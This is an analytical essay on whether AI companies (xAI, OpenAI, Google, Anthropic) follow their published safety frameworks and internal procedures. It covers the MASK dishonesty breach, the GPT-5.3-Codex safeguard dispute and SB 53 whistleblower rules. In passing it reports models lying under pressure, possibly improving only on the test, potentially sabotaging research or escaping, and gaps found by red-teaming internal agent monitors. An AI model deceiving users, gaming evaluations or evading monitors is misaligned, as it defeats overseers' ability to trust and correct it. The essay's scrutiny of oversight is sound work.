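On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework that said it would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on a public test called MASK. The test uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. For example, if a model correctly answers that a toy has been recalled, but then plays a salesperson and assures a customer that there was no recall, it has been dishonest on that question.

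xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days later, reported the test results of a new coding model. Its dishonesty rate was 71.9 percent, almost 22 points above the limit. Anyone with both documents could see the breach. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed it out, and Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported it the week Newsom signed SB 53.

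xAI didn't mention the limit in the model card. It wrote that the score did not pose "serious concerns", because the model was meant for coding and xAI didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant. It also suggested that its safety training might have raised the score, by teaching the model to answer any question that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited.

These might be good reasons for a different rule, but the published limit had no exception for coding models. xAI acknowledged in the same card that customers could use the model for general chat. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models designed to act as agents, as this one was.

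xAI had a better defence available, because its framework's exception for releases whose benefits outweigh the risks can apply to "a particular modality and/or type of release". A coding model might qualify. But xAI's example was a model with risky hacking abilities released to trusted parties, whereas it offered Grok Code Fast 1 through outside partners and its business API. It also didn't invoke the exception in the card.

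California could not have enforced the limit, because SB 53's duties hadn't yet taken effect. The main consequence for xAI was bad publicity. According to Gallagher, xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but evidently means dishonesty.) xAI may have made the model more honest, or only better at this test.

The limit was easy to check but a poor safety rule, because a model could pass while lying on almost half the questions. The AI Lab Watch newsletter version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* adds that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster caused by a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend.

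### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The model had passed the preset thresholds on all three hacking evaluations, so OpenAI could not rule out high capability and treated the model as high as a precaution. In one evaluation, the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

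OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table with columns for the capability, risk and required safeguards at each level. For High hacking ability, the safeguards column requires protection against misuse for external deployment and protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", since a model that OpenAI's own staff use widely might sabotage research or try to escape.

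OpenAI did not claim that its misalignment safeguards met this standard. It monitored its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report the framework describes. It argued that the framework didn't require the safeguards for this model. OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that the model had that ability.

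The Midas Project alleged that the release violated SB 53. OpenAI was confident it had complied, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reported that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

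OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the table, though in the risk column, where they introduce the danger that an autonomous model could get around OpenAI's controls. The heading of the safeguards column calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so OpenAI could argue that it needed these safeguards only if that danger existed. Ten months before the dispute, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave the same interpretation of the rule as the critics later did, but qualified it with "probably".

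The critics still have the better reading. The safeguards column makes large-scale internal deployment a condition and doesn't mention autonomy. The framework also lists claims OpenAI could make to show a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and one of them is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that claim in a safeguards report, rather than treating it as a reason it didn't need one.

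Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to judge how autonomous the model was. OpenAI lacked a robust test, so it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group. The evidence in its system card was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

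OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It assumed the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework at the time, as seems likely, even an honest misreading of the table could still be a violation, because the adherence duty has no good-faith exception.

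### Google's evaluations of Gemini 3 Deep Think

A week after OpenAI's release, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for hard reasoning problems. Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* also covers its results on physics and chemistry olympiads and programming problems. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use the new version in the Gemini app, and researchers and companies could apply for early API access (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands Gemini Deep Think for research, APIs*).

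According to Gallagher, Google promised in its framework to run evaluations whenever a model update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A rise from 31.1 to 84.6 percent on abstract puzzles looks material. Solving such puzzles isn't dangerous in itself, but the promise wasn't limited to dangerous improvements.

Gallagher asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, presumably those in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published three months earlier. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had conducted "additional safety evaluations" and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Both answers could be true, but Gallagher's account gives no dates, test names or results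 for the additional evaluations. Google DeepMind's website, however, says readers can see "the full results" in its safety reports.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the upgrade and published a separate *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026). Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, described the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that people used that model for seven days while Google pointed to evaluations of its predecessor. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check which model a product runs on.

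Google may well have kept its promise. The passage Gallagher quotes requires evaluations but not their publication, so Google could have satisfied it with private tests before the launch. SB 53, which requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new model, might require more. If Gallagher's inference is right, Google arguably should have published that report when it upgraded Deep Think, rather than a week later.

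### What outsiders need in order to check a promise

The table compares what outsiders had to work with in each dispute.

| Company | Published rule | Published evidence | What outsiders lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Dishonesty below 50 percent on MASK | A score of 71.9 percent | Nothing they needed to compare the score with the limit |
| OpenAI | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment at High hacking ability | The High rating and a description of the monitoring | A clear statement on whether autonomy mattered, and a robust test of it |
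| Google | Evaluations after a material increase in performance | Higher benchmark scores | The additional evaluations, and confirmation of which model was running |

Readers needed xAI's score as well as its limit to catch the company. xAI set another limit in the same framework, that its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The questions come from an internal benchmark, and the card for Grok Code Fast 1 gives no score on it, so readers can't tell whether xAI met this limit.

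The missing information was not necessarily sensitive. OpenAI could have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to its table without helping an attacker. Google could have listed the names and dates of its additional tests, even if it withheld the results.

Publication may also have affected how OpenAI handled the gap internally. Its staff wrote the note about ambiguous wording before the Midas Project made its allegation, presumably because someone had compared the launch with the public framework. If the safeguard rule had been in an unpublished procedure, OpenAI could have reinterpreted it without telling anyone.

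These disputes can't show whether companies follow public rules better than private ones. Outsiders would rarely hear about a broken internal rule, so the known cases all involve published text. Publication can also lead to false accusations, and a company may have to answer questions about its tests even if it ran every one it promised.

### Whether companies respond by publishing less

A company's lawyers could conclude from these disputes that exact promises are dangerous. xAI published a numerical commitment and plainly broke it, while OpenAI and Google could still deny breaking their rules. Since January 2026, a breach as clear as xAI's could also lead to a lawsuit.

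OpenAI's binding framework of May 2026 fits this explanation. OpenAI published it less than four months after the dispute, and it contains nothing equivalent to the contested safeguard rule. It covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight. If OpenAI released a similar model under this framework, the Midas Project would have no specific misalignment safeguard to accuse it of skipping.

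Two months after the Deep Think dispute, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework, which contains the looser rule on reassessing models. A material increase in performance is no longer enough on its own to require reassessment, so the spokesperson's first answer might have been sufficient under the new rule.

The timing is suggestive, but both companies may have based their changes on the wording of European rules. OpenAI wrote its May document partly as a summary for the EU. In it, OpenAI also promises to update its reports on models covered by the EU AI Act when the basis for accepting their risks has been "materially undermined". The condition that Google added has very similar wording.

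xAI had the most obvious reason to give up on numbers, but it didn't do so. In a framework written for SB 53 and dated 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) still announced "quantitative thresholds". In a further version from June 2026, xAI (2026) continued to list a tendency to deceive users among the model behaviours that its safety evaluations address. This counts against the idea that one embarrassing breach is enough to make a company stop publishing thresholds.

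OpenAI also continued to use its public thresholds for its most capable models. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. In September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

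OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements but continued some training and evaluations that did. Those requirements may be the safeguards the framework calls for. But the framework doesn't define the Critical standard, so outsiders know the rule exists but can't easily tell whether OpenAI followed it.

OpenAI has since published more exact numbers. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, states that when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In November, OpenAI described a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

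These numbers are hard to reconcile with a general retreat from precision. But OpenAI published the 30-minute rule in a blog post about its current practice, not in its binding framework, so missing the deadline would probably not breach its duty to adhere to that framework. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a missed deadline, because if staff let a suspicious training run continue for an hour, the evidence would be in OpenAI's internal alert logs.

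## Whether internal procedures are specific and bind staff

The case for keeping detailed procedures inside companies depends on staff having exact rules and following them. Suppose the company with the 50 practice networks keeps its 14-day retest deadline in an internal procedure. On day 12, the head of product asks the testing team to postpone the retest and help with a launch. No customer or journalist knows about the deadline, so only people inside the company can press the team to meet it.

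### What can make an internal rule binding

The company could discipline staff who miss the deadline. Most employees in California work at will, so an employer can generally dismiss someone for breaking an internal rule, whether or not the rule is public. But managers decide whether to punish anyone, and they can waive the rule by doing nothing. The head of product may also have more influence over the testers' careers than whoever wrote the procedure. Outsiders would rarely learn that staff missed the deadline or that managers excused it.

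Commercial pressure can make managers more lenient. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, warned that the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules". Hitzig was worried about OpenAI's pledges on advertising, but a safety team approaching a launch date could face similar incentives.

Developers seem to enforce some internal rules firmly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. But there seems to be no public case of a developer disciplining someone for skipping a safety test. Perhaps staff don't skip them, or companies handle such cases privately.

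A sign-off gate in the release software is harder to ignore. The software could block a model's release to customers until someone uploads a passing test result and the head of security approves it. An executive or an engineer with administrator rights could probably still override the gate in an emergency. Outsiders wouldn't see the override, but it should leave a record that an auditor could find.

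However, a release gate wouldn't enforce the 14-day deadline, because staff can keep using the model internally while the company holds it back from customers. The software would have to cut off internal access on day 15, which would annoy many more people. OpenAI's mechanism for stopping a research model within 35 seconds suggests that a cut-off is technically feasible, but someone still has to decide when to use it.

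Gates that rely on people to wait for approval are weaker still. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the tests. The public learned of this only in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described it to the *New York Times*. Microsoft first denied the account, then confirmed it and said the board had later approved the tests. The rule was clear enough for an employee to notice the breach.

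A board committee could overrule the head of product, but only if it knew about the delay. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually approve a risk report before they share it with the board. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the person who enforces the policy can often decide that it doesn't apply.

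Anthropic's directors would be most likely to hear about a breach if an employee reported it. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose between at least two recipients. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but says only that it "may" tell the public.

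Internal auditors could compare every retest with its deadline, which directors would hardly have time to do. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed the main procedural commitments. It doesn't promise to publish the results. The reviews concern the policy, so they may not cover the detailed test protocols that staff use to carry it out. If internal auditors report to the chief executive, they may hesitate to write that the chief executive waived a rule.

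Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders a somewhat better chance of learning about a lapse, because each must discuss noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards departed, even temporarily, from what the previous report described. If the invented company made the same promise and had mentioned its 14-day deadline in one report, it would probably have to explain the late retest in the next. If it had never mentioned the deadline, it could argue that it didn't have to explain the retest.

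### SB 53's governance requirement

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". "These processes" most naturally refers to the ones the framework covers, so the requirement doesn't make every rule in a staff manual binding, though it can still affect unpublished rules indirectly.

Suppose the company keeps the 14-day deadline private but promises in its published framework that its internal audit team will check every quarter whether staff followed the testing procedures. If an executive cancels the check, the company has broken its framework and the attorney general can sue. The company could drop the promise for the future, but it would have to publish the revised framework and a justification. This makes the check harder to waive quietly than the deadline.

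The company could also publish only a statement that it "maintains appropriate governance practices", which would be very hard to breach. Google DeepMind's one-paragraph governance section is closer to this. None of the three state laws will give outsiders a routine way to check whether a developer's governance practices work until Illinois starts requiring audits of internal controls in 2028.

### When staff can safely report a broken internal rule

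An employee may be the only person who can tell outsiders that the company retested late. SB 53 may protect a tester who reports this, for example to California's attorney general, depending on her job, what she reports and whom she tells.

The Act's special protections are for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The tester probably qualifies. The engineer who maintains the release software might not, even if he saw an executive override the gate. Contractors don't qualify because late amendments removed them, according to the California Legislature's September analysis. If the company had hired an outside firm to run the retest, the person who knew most about the delay might have no protection under the Act. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments narrowed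 eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

The tester must also have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Missing an unpublished deadline is not automatically either. The table applies this test to several versions of her report, assuming the description reading of SB 53.

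| What the tester reports | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|
| The company missed a 14-day deadline in its published framework | Yes, as a violation of the Act |
| The company missed a deadline that appears only in an internal procedure, and the model then passed its retest | Probably not |
| The company missed the internal deadline after publicly promising to follow the procedure | Probably, as a breach of the framework |
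| The company missed the internal deadline and then told customers it always retests within 14 days | Probably, as a false statement about managing catastrophic risk |
| The company missed the internal deadline, and she has good evidence that the model could soon cause a billion-dollar cyberattack | Yes, as a specific and substantial danger |

The tester doesn't have to prove that she is right. Because no court has rejected the protocols reading, she could argue that she reasonably believed the late retest was a violation. That might protect her even if a court later disagreed, but she would be risking her job on an unsettled legal question.

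Whether the Act protects her also depends on timing. On day 20, she might know that the new safeguards were weak and that staff were letting the model work on real networks, which could give her reasonable cause to believe the danger was serious. By day 31, the model has passed its retest, so reasonable cause would be harder to show. The internal rule is partly meant to make staff act before they have strong evidence of danger, but the Act may not protect her until she has that evidence.

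To be protected, a covered employee must also report to a recipient the Act lists: the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside research groups. The Act strongly protects those who qualify. If the company punishes an employee for a protected report, she only has to show that the report was a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

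California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, still protects other employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law. The release engineer could therefore use it to report that the company had missed a published deadline, but missing an internal deadline does not by itself break the law.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for safety staff to report the same two subjects. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. The employee needs only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than reasonable cause. A company can also accept other complaints, as Anthropic does for suspected breaches of its voluntary policy. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against staff who make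 those reports, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people publicly raising safety concerns. These promises help, but Anthropic could amend the policy that contains them.

### Internal rules that have become public

Some of the best evidence that internal procedures can be specific comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected security breaches contains a trigger, a deadline and a required action, so a team on a night shift could follow it. But OpenAI chose which rule to publish, and its other procedures may be vaguer.

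Leaks and interviews reflect less well on developers. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported that the team received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

The shortfall shows that an exact number may not bind managers if nobody can enforce it. It doesn't show that unpublished rules are weaker than public ones, because this pledge was public. Publishing the number still helped outsiders, who could compare it with what insiders said the team received. They would have had much less to compare if OpenAI had promised only "substantial" computing power.

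The *New Yorker* also reported that OpenAI insiders said the company's charter no longer guided its behaviour. An independent investigation into the allegations behind the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 ended without a written report. A later auditor could interview the people involved but would have no written findings to review.

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents they would not otherwise publish. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI has put internal messages and sworn testimony on the public record, but the best-known material concerns the company's structure and Sam Altman's brief removal as CEO. It contains little about how engineers run a dangerous-capability test or who can waive a deadline.

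### What reviewers have seen inside

Several developers have let outsiders examine their internal systems. In June, METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents, and had found weaknesses. In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that a review with inside access had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which OpenAI then acted on. Reuters reported in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) that METR had not evaluated OpenAI's fixes.

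The OpenAI review suggests that private access can improve safety without full publication. The reviewers gave OpenAI's researchers and security staff a 61-page internal report, far more than a reader of the company's published framework could have contributed. But the exercise tested a monitoring system, and how well a monitor works doesn't show whether staff followed written procedures.

Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have a similar limit, because the company doesn't specifically ask reviewers to check whether staff met internal deadlines. In one such review in 2025, METR examined a pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but this doesn't show whether staff followed their procedures. The yearly procedural review comes closer to checking that, at least for the commitments in the public policy.

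OpenAI may soon provide better evidence. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, publication and discussions with employees. An assessor who can talk to the testers could ask what happened the last time a retest was late, and then ask for the logs. The publication rules will partly determine whether the public learns the answer.

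### What departing staff have reported

Before he left OpenAI, David Robinson's job was to explain the company's safety work to the public. He led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI's culture was broken. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but argued that the company rushed from launch to launch without enough care.

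Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The reply was more a list of improvements than a direct answer to Robinson's complaint about pace.

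Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) describes Robinson as a link between the teams building the models and informed outsiders, not as a programmer. He was therefore well placed to notice gaps between what teams told him and what OpenAI published, but less able to judge the tests. Press accounts of his essay focus on the company's pace and on failures such as the Hugging Face hack, and don't identify a written rule that staff knowingly broke.

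If Robinson is right about the culture, making internal procedures more exact or publishing them may not help much. He wants AI companies to copy the layers of backup in nuclear power plants, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. American nuclear plants also have federal inspectors permanently stationed on site, so the public doesn't have to rely only on the operator's culture.

Constantin reported that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the week Robinson's essay appeared, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is probably the best public example of a developer's internal tests stopping a commercially important release, and it counts against the view that commercial pressure always overrides internal safety rules. But OpenAI was under close scrutiny after the recent hack, and executives may have decided that launching was too risky even if no written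 rule required them to stop it.

Staff changes can weaken internal rules even if nobody deliberately breaks them. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and that the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July, with an interim leader taking over some of the work. If a procedure requires approval from a team that no longer exists, a manager has to decide who can give it instead. There is no public evidence that an approval lapsed at OpenAI for this reason, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear if one did.

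### Why the known cases are a poor sample

People who resign in protest are more likely to write essays than people who are satisfied with how their company handles safety, so their accounts may make internal rules look weaker than they are. Documents that companies choose to publish have the opposite bias, since few companies would disclose the deadlines they missed.

Outside reviews have their own biases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's assessment of their internal AI agents for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company. It said the companies could not edit the public report but approved which of their non-public evidence it could include. Companies that agree to such a review may also be more careful than those that don't. Most of the leaks and departures described here concern OpenAI, and they provide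 almost no information about internal procedures at xAI, Amazon or Microsoft.

The evidence shows that some internal rules are specific, that a company with a thin public framework may still have detailed rules, and that inside access can lead to fixes. It doesn't show that staff usually follow internal rules when a launch is at stake, because the very few known cases are mixed. No large developer appears to publish how many internal safety deadlines it missed or waived in a year, so outsiders can't tell whether a retest on day 30 would be unusual.
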